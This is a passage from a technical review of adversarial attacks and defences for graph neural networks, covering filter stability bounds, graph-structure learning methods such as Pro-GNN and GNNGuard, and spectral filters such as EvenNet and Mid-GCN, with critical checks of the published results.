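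An experiment on trained networks also suggests that they are more sensitive to changes at low frequencies. *Low-Rank Projections of GCNs Laplacian* (2021) measured how strongly a GCN's loss reacts to small changes in each eigenvalue. After training, changes at low frequencies generally mattered more than changes at high frequencies, though Pubmed was an exception. In image classification, changes at high frequencies usually matter more.

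### From filters to whole networks

The constants above describe a single filter, but a network applies many filters in sequence. Gama and colleagues prove that the constant for a network with L layers and F features per hidden layer is at most L · Fᴸ⁻¹ times the constant for its filters. This factor is 32 for two layers with 16 hidden features, as in Kipf and Welling's GCN, and 768 for three layers of the same width. The result assumes one input feature, one output feature and filters that never amplify a component.

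Their bounds for single filters also contain the factor 1 + δ√N, where δ measures how far the eigenvectors of E differ from those of S. Since δ can be as large as 8, this factor can reach 417 for a graph with as many nodes as Cora. The factor disappears if E is close to a multiple of the identity, so that all edges change by nearly the same proportion, but an attacker who inserts a few edges leaves the existing ones unchanged.

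Gama and colleagues also use their theory to explain why networks can outperform single filters. Under relative perturbations, a linear filter cannot both be stable and distinguish high frequencies from one another. A nonlinear function such as ReLU moves part of the high-frequency information to lower frequencies, where a stable filter in the next layer can use it.

Training alone does not produce a small constant, so *Training Stable Graph Neural Networks Through Constrained Learning* (2021) adds a limit on the output change to the training problem, and Gama and colleagues add a penalty on |λh′(λ)|. Stability also depends on the architecture. In *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Representational Capacity in Graph Neural Networks*, Gao, Prorok and Isufi (2023) analysed a framework that covers more than twenty architectures and found that networks with fewer free parameters were more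 stable but could represent fewer functions. For example, a graph convolution, which has one number per step, is more stable than a variant that learns a separate number for every node or edge.

### Which edges change a filter most

Stability constants have to be multiplied by ‖E‖, which depends on the edges the attacker chooses. Kenlay and colleagues bound it through the row sums of E. The norm of a symmetric matrix is at most its largest row sum, counting every entry as positive. If the degrees in a node's neighbourhood change little, the row sum for that node is at most about

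Δ⁺/√(d′δ′) + Δ⁻/√(dδ)

where Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are the numbers of edges added and deleted at the node, d is its degree and δ the smallest degree among its neighbours. The primes mark values after the attack. A third term accounts for changes in degree, and the full theorem requires that no node's degree doubles. Edits therefore change a filter little if they connect high-degree nodes and do not cluster around any one node.

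For example, suppose every node in a graph without self-loops has three neighbours, and an attacker adds one edge between two distant nodes. The new edge's entry in E is 1/4 and the largest absolute row sum of E is 0.38, so ‖E‖ lies between 0.25 and 0.38. If every node has 19 neighbours instead, ‖E‖ lies between 0.05 and 0.08. These bounds are about five times smaller, which matches the ratio in the worked attack on targets with three and 19 neighbours.

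To test these predictions, Kenlay and colleagues generated random graphs with 100 nodes and changed 10% of the edges in six different ways. The filter had the response 1/(1 + μ), and the features were smooth signals with an equal amount of noise. A projected-gradient attack changed the output most. A strategy that greedily minimised the largest row sum changed it least overall, but not on graphs in which all nodes had similar degrees. The edges changed by the attack tended to be at low-degree nodes on graphs with a few hubs, and next to each other on graphs with equal degrees.

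The largest row sum correlated closely with the true norm (r = 0.90), so it is a useful guide to the norm. The degree-based bound was much looser, particularly on graphs with hubs. In the example with three neighbours per node, the full formula gives 0.79, about twice the actual row sum.

An attack spread over the whole graph can also cause many errors while ‖E‖ stays small, because the norm measures the largest effect on any one pattern of features, not the number of affected nodes. If an attacker adds a thousand edges so far apart that no two affect the same nodes, ‖E‖ is the same as for a single edge.

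The reverse problem arises for a single edge. In a graph with as many nodes as Cora, three neighbours per node and features of ±1, the bound ‖E‖ ≤ 0.38 would allow about 400 nodes' features to change from +1 to 0 after one multiplication, but the new edge can affect only its two endpoints and their six neighbours.

A stability bound can prove that an output will stay close to its original value, but a high bound does not prove that a filter is fragile. To guarantee a prediction, the bound must also be smaller than the margin by which the correct class outscores the others. Robustness certificates provide this guarantee, and researchers can compute them exactly for PageRank models.

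### Low frequencies that do and do not resist an attack

The bounds so far treat a filter as a whole. Chang, Rong and colleagues (2021) examine which components of the Laplacian survive a structural attack in *Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks*. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) summarise the theorem in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*: a component is stable only if its eigenvalue lies within a particular robust interval, so a low frequency alone does not guarantee stability.

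A first-order calculation shows why components can react so differently. Let uᵢ be a component's value at node i, divided by √d̃ᵢ. Adding an edge between nodes p and q shifts the component's frequency μ by about

(uₚ − u_q)² − μ(uₚ² + u_q²)

If the component separates the classes of p and q, the two values have opposite signs. The shift is (4 − 2μ)u² when the values are u and −u, and −2μu² when both are u. At μ = 0.1, the first shift is 19 times as large in magnitude as the second. A heterophilous edge therefore shifts the low-frequency components that distinguish the two classes and has little effect on those that do not. Dividing by √d̃ᵢ also makes the shift smaller at high-degree nodes, which agrees with the results of Kenlay and colleagues.

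Chang and colleagues used their theorem to design a defence, GCN-LFR, which trains a GCN with an auxiliary network intended to transfer the robustness of the low-frequency components to it. They report that GCN-LFR resisted poisoning attacks across five datasets and five GCN-based models without losing accuracy on clean graphs. Their theorem gives a reason to select components instead of relying on a higher power of Â, because a higher power keeps all the lowest frequencies, including those the attacker has moved.

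### Replacing powers with neighbourhoods

In *A Robust Alternative for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks via Graph Neighborhood Filters*, Tenorio, Rey and colleagues (2021) keep the long range of high-order filters but replace the k-th power of the adjacency matrix A with a matrix that has a 1 wherever the shortest path between two nodes has exactly k steps, and a 0 elsewhere. In *Power up! Robust Graph Convolutional Network via Graph Powering*, Jin, Chang and colleagues also modify the graph's powers to defend against changes to its edges.

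A neighbourhood filter counts each node once, at its shortest distance, whereas walks can reach the same node many times. Tenorio and colleagues prove that an attack does not change this filter if the filter covers every distance with equal weight and the graph is connected before and after the attack. Under these conditions, the neighbourhood matrices sum to a matrix of ones, whatever the edges are. But the filter then gives every node the same output, the sum of all nodes' features, so it cannot classify the nodes.

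For other weights, they offer the intuition that if an attacker breaks one shortest path, another of the same length often remains, and that more alternatives should exist at longer distances. This is plausible for deletions, but an inserted edge between distant nodes creates shortcuts that existing paths can't offset. In a large graph with four neighbours per node and few short cycles, the share of node pairs at distance k that are that close only because of the new edge grows with k. If the graph has as many nodes as Cora, this share is 0.018% at one step, 0.049% at two and 0.082% at three. The walk count follows a similar pattern.

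In their experiment on Citeseer, random insertions and deletions lowered the accuracy of networks with ordinary polynomial filters, while the accuracy of networks with neighbourhood filters stayed roughly constant. On random graphs, the error of ordinary filters also grew rapidly with their order. That comparison used unnormalised powers of A, whose entries grow very large, so it is weak evidence about powers of Â.

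None of these tests used edges chosen by an attacker. Tenorio and colleagues leave a theory of robustness to future work, partly because the neighbourhood matrices do not share eigenvectors, so the usual frequency analysis does not apply.

### Attacks that smoothing does not shrink

Smoothing has a different limit when an attacker can alter features instead of edges. Mafi and colleagues study a GCN without ReLU, in which changing the features by ΔX changes the output after L layers by ÂᴸΔXW, where W is the product of all the weight matrices. They ask which ΔX of a given total size changes the output most.

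Their separation principle splits the answer into a weight factor, which depends only on the weights and specifies which features to change, and a graph factor, which depends only on the graph and specifies how much to change each node, in proportion to √d̃ᵢ. The graph factor is the component at frequency 0, which Â multiplies by exactly 1, so its gain is 1 at any depth. A disturbance at frequency 0.5 shrinks to 25% after two layers and 3% after five. The total damage may still vary with depth because networks of different depth may have different weights.

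Personalised PageRank and the heat kernel have the same problem, since both also have a response of 1 at frequency 0. On Cora-ML, an attack computed for a GCN lowered that GCN's accuracy by 57.4 points and that of four other architectures, including APPNP, by 56.0 to 58.3 points. On graphs with binary features, the attack transferred much less well to other architectures, because the networks did not share the same weight factor.

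On Cora, the strongest version of the attack tested reduced a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 16.0%. This is close to the one in seven that a classifier would get right by always choosing the same class if all classes were equally large. One would expect this result from a change that pushes all nodes in the same direction. Training the network to keep its output stable under this attack raised its accuracy under attack to 41.3% and lowered its accuracy on clean data by only half a point. Mafi and colleagues did not test this defence against attacks that use other frequencies.

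They also report results for three heterophilous graphs, but they give the largest eigenvalue of the normalised adjacency matrix as 2.2 to 2.3. Under their own definition this eigenvalue is always 1, so those results are not a clean test of the theorem. The theorem covers only changes to features, and they leave changes to edges open.

On a connected graph, a defender could remove the component at frequency 0, which reflects only the node degrees. The attacker would then use the next-lowest frequency, where the gain does fall with depth. But on a homophilous graph that component is likely to carry class information, which shrinks by the same factor as the attack. Mafi and colleagues similarly argue that shrinking the network's weights reduces the effect of the attack and the margins between classes equally, so the network is no harder to fool.

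## Learning a cleaner graph from high-order structure

A filter with a small stability constant limits the harm from a false edge but leaves the edge in the graph. A defender can also try to repair the graph. Early defences of this kind deleted or down-weighted edges between dissimilar nodes. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020) went further in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* with Pro-GNN, which learns a new adjacency matrix together with the classifier. Yang and colleagues added the powers of Â to Pro-GNN's objective.

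### Deleting edges between dissimilar nodes

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, began with an experiment on a single paper in Cora-ML. After a Nettack attack, a GCN misclassified the paper with a confidence of 0.998. They then retrained the GCN from the attacked graph and let training adjust the weight of every edge, but changed nothing else. The GCN now classified the paper correctly with a confidence of 0.912. It had learned low weights for most of the edges linking the paper to others that shared few words with it.

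A fixed rule can do much the same without extra parameters. For two nodes with binary features, the Jaccard similarity is

J = M₁₁ / (M₀₁ + M₁₀ + M₁₁)

where M₁₁ is the number of features that both nodes have, and M₀₁ and M₁₀ count the features that only one of them has. The defence, GCN-Jaccard, deletes every edge with J = 0 and trains an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph. (Hou and colleagues list it as Jaccard-GCN.)

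On clean graphs, the deletions barely changed accuracy, which went from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer, although these averages leave out runs with unusually low accuracy. Wu and colleagues then attacked 40 nodes in each graph. Under Nettack, the undefended GCN classified only 2.5% of these nodes correctly on both graphs, while GCN-Jaccard classified 60% correctly on Cora-ML and 77.5% on Citeseer.

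With a threshold of zero, an edge stays even if the two papers have 20 words each and share only one, which makes J 1/39, or 0.026. Jin and colleagues therefore tuned the threshold between 0.01 and 0.1 when they used GCN-Jaccard as a baseline. But a higher threshold also deletes more genuine edges, and the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* points out that a step that runs before training cannot use the classifier to correct such mistakes.

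### Giving suspicious edges less weight

*GNNGuard* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) also compares neighbours, but does so inside the network, recalculating their similarities in every layer from the nodes' current representations.

In each layer, the method computes the cosine similarity between a node and each neighbour, then divides it by the sum of the similarities for all the node's neighbours. If n neighbours have a non-zero similarity, they split n/(n + 1) of the total weight in proportion to these values, and the node itself gets the rest. Suppose a node has three genuine neighbours with a similarity of 0.5 and a false one with a similarity of 0.1. Each genuine neighbour gets a weight of 0.25, the node itself 0.20 and the false neighbour 0.05. A plain mean would give all five nodes a weight of 0.20.

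A small learned function then decides whether to drop each edge. Finally, GNNGuard mixes the new weights with those from the previous layer so the graph does not change abruptly between layers. On a large citation network, Nettack reduced a GCN's accuracy on the targeted nodes to 23.5%. The full defence raised it to 42.5%, compared with 40.5% without mixing in the previous layer's weights and 35.0% without dropping edges.

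On Cora, GNNGuard helped more as Metattack was allowed to change more edges. It raised the GCN's accuracy from 77.1% to 77.6% when the attack could change 5% of the edges, and from 53.1% to 72.9% when it could change 25%.

Zhang and Zitnik also write that GNNGuard restores accuracy under targeted attacks to about its level before the attack. For a GCN on Cora, they compare 70.5% under attack with GNNGuard to 82.6% on the clean graph. But they chose target nodes that the network already classified correctly, so the right baseline for these nodes is close to 100%.

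For heterophilous graphs, GNNGuard replaces feature similarity with similarity of structural role, measured by the small patterns, such as triangles and stars, around each node. On a synthetic graph, this raised a GCN's accuracy under Nettack from 38.5% to 71.5%. The classes in that graph were the structural roles themselves, so the result shows that GNNGuard works when the defender knows which kind of similarity corresponds to class.

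### Pro-GNN's objective

GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard judge edges by their endpoints. Pro-GNN also uses properties of the whole graph. Jin and colleagues observed that Metattack joins nodes with large feature differences and raises the rank and the singular values of the adjacency matrix. They therefore look for a matrix S that undoes these changes while staying close to the attacked matrix A:

minimise ‖A − S‖² + α‖S‖₁ + β‖S‖\* + λ tr(XᵀL̂X) + γ L_GNN

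S has to be symmetric, with entries between 0 and 1. The weights α, β, λ and γ set the importance of each term:

- ‖A − S‖² is the sum of the squared changes to all entries. It keeps S close to the attacked graph, on the assumption that most of its edges are genuine.
- ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries. Penalising it makes S sparse, because it pushes small entries to exactly zero.
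- ‖S‖\*, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values. Penalising it favours a low-rank matrix, which a few dominant patterns, such as communities, can describe.
- tr(XᵀL̂X) is the degree-adjusted roughness of the features, where L̂ is the normalised Laplacian of the learned graph S.
- L_GNN is the classification loss on the labelled nodes for a GCN that uses S as its graph.

A simplified case shows how the terms interact. Without the nuclear norm, the classification loss and the adjustment for degree, the best weight for an existing edge is

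1 − α/2 − λr/4

or zero if this is negative, where r is the squared feature difference across the edge. The sparsity term lowers all edges by the same amount, so it cannot tell false edges from genuine ones. The roughness term can, because it lowers each edge in proportion to r. With binary features, r counts the words that appear in only one of the two papers. Two papers with five words each and none in common have r = 10, while two with 20 words each and ten in common have r = 20. Unlike the Jaccard rule, this term therefore penalises the second pair more.

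A nuclear norm penalty can also favour deleting a genuine edge over a false one. In the two triangles, suppose the edge between nodes 3 and 4 is false. Deleting it lowers the nuclear norm of A from 8.29 to 8.00, but deleting the genuine edge between nodes 1 and 2 lowers it to 7.19. With self-loops, the penalty works as intended, because deleting the false edge lowers the norm from 7.46 to 6.00 and deleting the genuine one raises it to 7.78. However, Pro-GNN's S starts as A, without self-loops. The GCN adds them only when it normalises S, as *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) describes.

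The low-rank term has better evidence on real graphs. Jin and colleagues found that deleting Metattack's edges reduced the rank faster than deleting normal edges. When they used one term at a time on Cora and Citeseer, the low-rank term (the nuclear norm) helped most. The roughness term also mattered under strong attack. With 25% of Cora's edges changed, Pro-GNN's accuracy was 69.7% with the roughness term and 56.5% without it.

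Learning the graph and the classifier together helped mainly under weak attack. On Cora at a 5% perturbation rate, Pro-GNN reached 82.3% accuracy, while a version that first learned the graph and then trained the GCN reached 73.7%. At a 25% rate, the two-stage version was slightly ahead, with 70.6% against 69.7%.

### Adding the powers of Â

Yang and colleagues keep the sparsity, low-rank, roughness and classification terms. They replace ‖A − S‖² with penalties that compare the normalised learned matrix Ŝ with several powers of Â:

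η₁‖Ŝ − Â‖² + η₂‖Ŝ − Â²‖² + η₃‖Ŝ − Â³‖²

The sum can include powers up to any order K, and all the experiments use K = 3. The weights ηₖ set how strongly each power pulls the learned graph toward itself.

The three penalties amount to a single one. Completing the square gives

η‖Ŝ − M‖² + constant, with M = (η₁Â + η₂Â² + η₃Â³)/η

where η is the sum of the three weights. The method therefore pulls the learned graph towards a polynomial filter. With equal weights, the average order of this filter is 2, so a change E in Â can move the target M by up to 2‖E‖.

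The powers come from the attacked graph, the only one the defender has. Every false edge therefore enters all three targets, and the algorithm never recalculates them from the cleaner S. It alternates between the graph and the classifier in the same way as Pro-GNN's:

1. Set S to the attacked matrix A and choose random weights for the GCN.
2. Take a gradient step on S that reduces the penalties ηₖ‖Ŝ − Âᵏ‖², the roughness and the classification loss.
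3. Subtract a constant from every singular value of S and set negative results to zero, which lowers the rank.
4. Move every entry of S towards zero by a constant, setting it to zero if it would cross, which removes weak edges.
5. Set negative entries to 0 and entries above 1 to 1.
6. Train the GCN on S for a fixed number of steps, then return to step 2.

Steps 3 and 4 handle the nuclear norm and the sparsity term separately because neither has a gradient everywhere.

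As the walk counts showed, Â² weakens a false edge whose endpoints share no neighbours, but it also creates new links between the classes. The sparsity step could remove those links. In the two triangles with a false edge between nodes 3 and 4, the entries are:

| Pair of nodes | Â | Â² | Â², reduced by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, genuine edge | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 1 and 3, genuine edge | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
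| 3 and 4, false edge | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 1 and 4, no edge | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |

The false edge has 75% of the weight of the edge between nodes 1 and 2 in Â, 41% in Â² and 12% after the reduction. This is only an illustration, because the algorithm applies the reduction to S before normalising it. Still, it suggests how the method could work, even though the proofs about smoothness do not support the method. It also shows that the method needs genuine edges to join nodes that share neighbours and false edges to join nodes that do not.

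### Accuracy under attack

Yang and colleagues ran their experiments with *DeepRobust* (2020), a software library of attacks and defences that Jin and colleagues had also used. They trained on 10% of the nodes and averaged ten runs. Metattack changed between 0% and 25% of the edges before training. The accuracies in per cent at 25% are:

| Network | GCN | GCN without edges | GCN-Jaccard | Pro-GNN | Yang and colleagues |
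|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 47.5 | 62.1 | 60.8 | 69.7 | 71.5 |
| Citeseer | 56.9 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 69.0 | 70.8 |
| Polblogs | 49.2 | 51.8 | – | 63.2 | 83.0 |

The column for a GCN without edges comes from Jin and colleagues. GCN-Jaccard scores lower than this GCN on both citation networks, so at this budget a defender would do better to discard the graph than to delete only the dissimilar edges. Pro-GNN and the method of Yang and colleagues both score higher than the GCN without edges, so they still extract useful information from a heavily altered graph.

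The powers of Â add little to Pro-GNN on the citation networks. The difference in accuracy between the two methods, in percentage points, is:

| Edges changed | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 0.0 | 1.5 | 7.2 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 19.8 |

The gains of 1.8 points on Cora and Citeseer are about as large as the standard deviation between runs, which was 1.5 to 2.8 points. On Cora, the gain is only 0.9 points over the two-stage version of Pro-GNN. The gain of 19.8 points on Polblogs is much larger than the variation of four to five points there.

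Yang and colleagues also tested their method against Nettack and against random noise that at most doubled the number of edges in the graph. The method outperformed the baselines under Nettack, and its advantage under random noise was greatest when the noise was heavy. But all the Nettack targets had more than ten neighbours, which makes them harder to attack, so the Nettack results may overstate the robustness of a typical paper in Cora.

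To compare the orders, Yang and colleagues used one penalty ηₖ at a time. The first order gave the best accuracy under weak attacks, but its accuracy dropped sharply as the attacks grew stronger, and the second and third orders overtook it. The third order did better than the second under weak attacks and worse under strong ones. With 25% of the edges changed, the second order was best on all three networks, while the third was more sensitive to the choice of weight.

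The choice of target M may explain this pattern. When few edges are false, Â is close to the clean graph, so it is a good target. When many are false, fitting the learned graph to Â restores them, while Â² gives less weight to those without shared neighbours. However, the ablation compares the powers only with one another, so it does not show whether a simpler rule, such as deleting edges between nodes without shared neighbours, would do as well.

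### Problems with the comparison

Yang and colleagues write that their method improves on the GCN by 24.0 points on Cora, 18.9 on Citeseer and 33.8 on Polblogs at the highest budget. For Citeseer, however, their table shows 70.8% for their method and 56.9% for the GCN, a difference of 13.9 points. The other two figures agree with the table.

The baseline figures come from earlier work. Those for the GCN, GCN-Jaccard and Pro-GNN match the results of Jin and colleagues after rounding, as do all but one of the standard deviations. The Pro-GNN column combines two versions of that method, one with the roughness term and one without. For Polblogs, which has no features, it gives the results without the term. For Cora and Citeseer, it gives the better of the two results at each budget, which favors Pro-GNN.

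The new method's results on Cora at 0% and 5% perturbation are identical to those in the Pro-GNN column (83.4 ± 0.5 and 82.8 ± 0.4), which is more puzzling. Two different methods would rarely have the same mean and standard deviation at both perturbation rates. If tuning had switched off the higher powers, the results should be similar but not necessarily identical, because the first penalty would still compare normalised matrices, unlike Pro-GNN's.

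*Elastic Graph Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced another of the baselines, gives almost the same figures for the GCN as Jin and colleagues. *Enhancing Robustness of Graph Neural Networks through p-Laplacian* (2024) repeats Pro-GNN's 79.03 ± 0.59 for Cora at 10%, and *Robust Graph Neural Networks using Weighted Graph Laplacian* (2022) reuses Pro-GNN's attack splits. Sharing attacked graphs makes methods easier to compare, but several papers can then report the same result without anyone having reproduced it. A method may also suit one particular split. Ngo and colleagues criticise fixed splits for this reason and use five random ones, tuning every model on each.

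Yang and colleagues cite GNNGuard but do not include it in their table, and results from different set-ups cannot replace a direct comparison. GNNGuard's reported 72.9% on Cora at 25% is higher than their method's 71.5%, but the undefended GCN also did better in Zhang and Zitnik's GNNGuard experiment, with 53.1% against 47.5%. GNNGuard's gain over the GCN is therefore smaller, at 19.8 points against 24.0.

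Yang and colleagues did not test their method against an adaptive attack. They used Metattack, which selects edges using an undefended surrogate model. An attacker who knew their objective could look for harmful edges between nodes that share neighbours.

### Why is the gain so large on Polblogs?

Unequal degrees are one possible explanation. If a few popular blogs receive a large share of the links, longer walks could dilute a false edge between two obscure blogs more than they would in a network whose nodes have similar degrees. Yang and colleagues did not test this, and scaling by degree in Â removes much of the dilution.

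The density of the network could also matter. A blog in Polblogs has about 27 neighbours on average, compared with four for a paper in Cora. Two linked blogs with the same politics are therefore more likely to have neighbours in common, and these shared neighbours protect genuine edges in Â². In a sparse citation network, the endpoints of many genuine edges may share no more neighbours than those of false edges.

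A third possibility is that, regardless of the network's shape, the powers help more on Polblogs because it has no features, which makes any other information about the edges more useful. On Cora and Citeseer, the roughness term already identifies many false edges, so the powers can add less. Running both methods on Cora without the roughness term would help to separate these explanations. Pro-GNN loses 13 points on Cora at the highest budget without that term. If the powers recovered most of that loss, missing features would be enough to explain much of the gain on Polblogs.

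### The cost of learning a graph

Learning S takes a lot of memory and computation because the matrix has an entry for every pair of nodes, and step 3 of the algorithm has to decompose it repeatedly. For Pubmed, with 19,717 nodes, S has 389 million entries and takes up about 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes each. A graph with a million nodes would need four terabytes. GNNGuard avoids this by storing weights only for existing edges, so the memory and computation it needs grow in proportion to the number of edges.

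Khan, Ben Hamza and Youssef (2025), in *Fixed-Point Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, cite the heavy computation of Pro-GNN's repeated updates as a reason to build robustness into the filter instead. Their network uses information from nodes several steps away but does not learn a new graph.

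## Filters designed to resist attack

Defending a graph neural network by changing only its filter takes less computation than learning a new graph. The defender keeps the attacked graph and designs the filter to pass the frequencies that attackers find hard to alter. Researchers disagree about which frequencies those are. Some designs keep both ends of the spectrum, some keep the middle, and some keep mainly the low end.

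Most of these designs leave out the self-loops. Let P be the adjacency matrix normalised without them. Like Â, P multiplies the component at frequency μ by 1 − μ, but its frequencies can come close to 2, so a filter's response to high frequencies matters more.

### GCN-SVD: the largest singular values

Huang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Mid-Pass Filtering Graph Convolutional Networks*, trace GCN-SVD to an observation about Nettack, whose changes mainly affect the small singular values of the adjacency matrix. Entezari and colleagues therefore proposed in 2020 to keep only the r largest singular values and set the rest to zero. For a normalised adjacency matrix, the singular values are |1 − μ|, so the filter's response is

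1 − μ if |1 − μ| ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

where τ is the r-th largest singular value. The filter keeps low and high frequencies and removes the middle. (Khan and colleagues describe it as keeping only low frequencies, which is true only if the graph has no components near frequency 2.)

GCN-SVD helps much less against Metattack. On Cora with 25% of the edges changed, Huang and colleagues report an accuracy of 52.1%, compared with 47.5% for a GCN. GCN-SVD was slightly less accurate than the GCN at 20%, and 2.9 points less accurate on the clean graph. Results on other networks vary. On Pubmed, Khan and colleagues found that the same attack lowered GCN-SVD's accuracy only from 83.4% to 82.7%, while the GCN's fell from 87.2% to 75.5%. On Photo and Computers, two networks of products that customers buy together, Li and colleagues found that GCN-SVD was about ten points less accurate than the GCN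 when Metattack changed 15% of the edges.

One weakness is the sharp cut-off, which makes the filter unstable, because a small shift in frequency can carry a component across it.

### EvenNet: the enemy of my enemy

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *EvenNet*, also keep both ends of the spectrum, but for a different reason. Their filter uses only even powers:

Z = Σₖ wₖ P²ᵏ t(X)

Here t is a small neural network that first processes each node's features separately, and training sets the weights wₖ. The k = 0 term uses only the node itself. Even powers multiply the components at μ and 2 − μ by the same factor, so the filter's response is symmetric about μ = 1.

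The idea comes from balance theory, a theory of social networks in which the friend of my friend and the enemy of my enemy are both my friends. Suppose there are two equally large classes and a fraction h of every node's neighbours share its class. A walk of k steps then ends in the class where it started with probability

½ (1 + (2h − 1)ᵏ)

For two steps, this is 0.68 at both h = 0.8 and h = 0.2. For three steps, it is 0.61 at h = 0.8 but 0.39 at h = 0.2. A network that has learned to rely on nodes three steps away in a homophilous graph will be misled by them in a heterophilous one, whereas nodes two steps away provide the same evidence in both.

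This matters for poisoning attacks because they lower homophily unevenly. After Metattack changed 20% of Cora's edges, Lei and colleagues measured a homophily of h = 0.42 in the training part of the graph and 0.70 in the test part. The network therefore learns its weights where edges are misleading and applies them where edges are mostly reliable. For nodes two steps apart, homophily was 0.52 in the training part and 0.65 in the test part, a gap of 0.13 instead of 0.28. After a projected-gradient attack that alternates with retraining, the two-step gap was only slightly smaller than the one-step gap, at 0.32 instead of 0.38.

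The rule that the enemy of an enemy is a friend is weaker when there are more than two classes. With seven equally large classes and h = 0.2, a two-step walk returns to its starting class with probability 0.2² + 0.8²/6 = 0.147, hardly more than the 0.143 expected by chance, so it usually ends in a different class. The same formula gives a two-step homophily of 0.23 for the training part of Cora, compared with the reported 0.52. Shared neighbours could explain some of the difference, and so could walks that go to a neighbour and straight back, if Lei and colleagues counted them.

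Even with two classes, an attack changes the two-step figure less than the one-step figure only if the values of h before and after the attack add up to less than 1.5. A mild attack that lowers h from 0.80 to 0.75, a drop of 0.05, lowers the two-step figure from 0.68 to 0.625, a drop of 0.055. If an attack brings h to 0.5, walks of any length are uninformative.

Lei and colleagues prove two results about transfer between graphs. The first assumes two classes and an h uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. It shows that an even filter gives at least as high an expected homophily after filtering as a filter with all powers, with less variation. The owner of a citation network knows more about h than this result assumes, since h is about 0.8 before an attack.

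The second result uses a loss that measures the mismatch between the filtered features and the class pattern, frequency by frequency. The loss is 0 for a perfect match and 2 if there is no correlation. The class pattern is mainly at low frequencies on a homophilous graph and mainly at high frequencies on a heterophilous one. A filter with a symmetric response treats low and high frequencies alike, so its loss differs less between the two kinds of graph than an unrestricted filter's does. The theorem requires the largest frequency to be exactly 2, which happens only if part of the graph is bipartite. An appendix discusses other cases.

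On synthetic graphs, EvenNet transfers very well from homophily to heterophily. Lei and colleagues trained models on homophilous graphs and tested them on equally informative heterophilous ones. EvenNet scored 95.3% on a homophilous test graph and 94.6% on a heterophilous one, while GPR-GNN, which learns a weight for every power, fell from 95.9% to 53.5%.

The gains under attack are much smaller. The table gives accuracies in per cent after each attack had changed 20% of the edges. ACM is a third network, with 3,025 nodes and three classes:

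| Attack and network | MLP | GCN | GCN-SVD | GPR-GNN | EvenNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack, Cora | 58.6 | 63.8 | 64.8 | 76.3 | 77.7 |
| Metattack, Citeseer | 62.9 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 69.6 | 71.0 |
| Metattack, ACM | 85.7 | 68.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| Projected gradient, Cora | 59.8 | 69.2 | 66.3 | 77.2 | 78.4 |
| Projected gradient, Citeseer | 63.7 | 68.0 | 65.0 | 72.8 | 73.5 |
| Projected gradient, ACM | 85.7 | 69.4 | 81.1 | 88.2 | 89.8 |

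Under attack, EvenNet beats the GCN by 5 to 21 points, but GPR-GNN already achieves most of that gain. Dropping the odd powers adds 0.7 to 1.6 points, but loses about as much on clean graphs: 1.1 points on Cora, 1.5 on Citeseer and 2.1 on Squirrel.

### Mid-GCN: the middle frequencies

Huang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that the middle of the spectrum is the safest part. They compared the eigenvalues of Cora and Citeseer before and after Metattack and found the smallest changes around μ = 1. Their filter is

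(αI − P)(I + P)XW

For α = 1 this is I − P², with the response μ(2 − μ). The response is 1 at μ = 1 and falls to 0 at μ = 0 and μ = 2.

One of their two theoretical arguments concerns the distance between the representations of two joined nodes. The low-pass filter I + P multiplies this distance by 1 − 1/√(dᵤdᵥ) and the high-pass filter I − P multiplies it by 1 + 1/√(dᵤdᵥ), while the mid-pass filter I − P² leaves it unchanged unless the nodes share neighbours. The distance therefore depends least on the nodes' degrees under the mid-pass filter. But this calculation leaves out the contributions of all the nodes' other neighbours, including any that an attacker adds.

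The other argument starts from the same first-order calculation that explained why some low-frequency components are less stable than others. For a new edge between nodes u and v, the eigenvalue λ = 1 − μ moves by about

2xᵤxᵥ − λ(xᵤ² + xᵥ²)

where xᵤ and xᵥ are the component's values at the two nodes, adjusted for degree. In the middle of the spectrum, the values of neighbours are nearly uncorrelated, so the product averages out to about zero, and λ is small too. Huang and colleagues conclude that the expected shift is smallest there.

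The theorem's average is taken over edges already in the graph, whereas attackers mostly add edges and choose which ones to add. The theorem also bounds only the size of the average shift, in which large shifts in opposite directions can cancel. Its conclusion is still plausible, because a heterophilous edge strongly changes the low-frequency components that separate the classes. But a classifier needs those components. In the two triangles without self-loops, the component nearest the class pattern has μ = 0.20. The filter I − P² shrinks it to 37% of its size but keeps 97% of a component at μ = 1.17 that is unrelated to class.

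Huang and colleagues also report that Metattack raises the rank of A² less than it raises the rank of A. But a symmetric matrix and its square always have the same rank, because squaring never turns a non-zero eigenvalue into zero. Any difference must come from rounding or from constructing A² in another way.

In an appendix, they argue that the filter transfers between a homophilous and a heterophilous ring, using a condition from Lei and colleagues that the response be the same at frequencies 0 and 2. The mid-pass filter satisfies this condition because its response is 0 at both. But the class pattern on these rings lies entirely at frequency 0 or 2, so the filter removes it in both cases, which makes the loss equal on the two rings but leaves the filter useless on both.

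More importantly, the networks in the experiments were not mid-pass filters. With a general α, the response is

(μ − 1 + α)(2 − μ)

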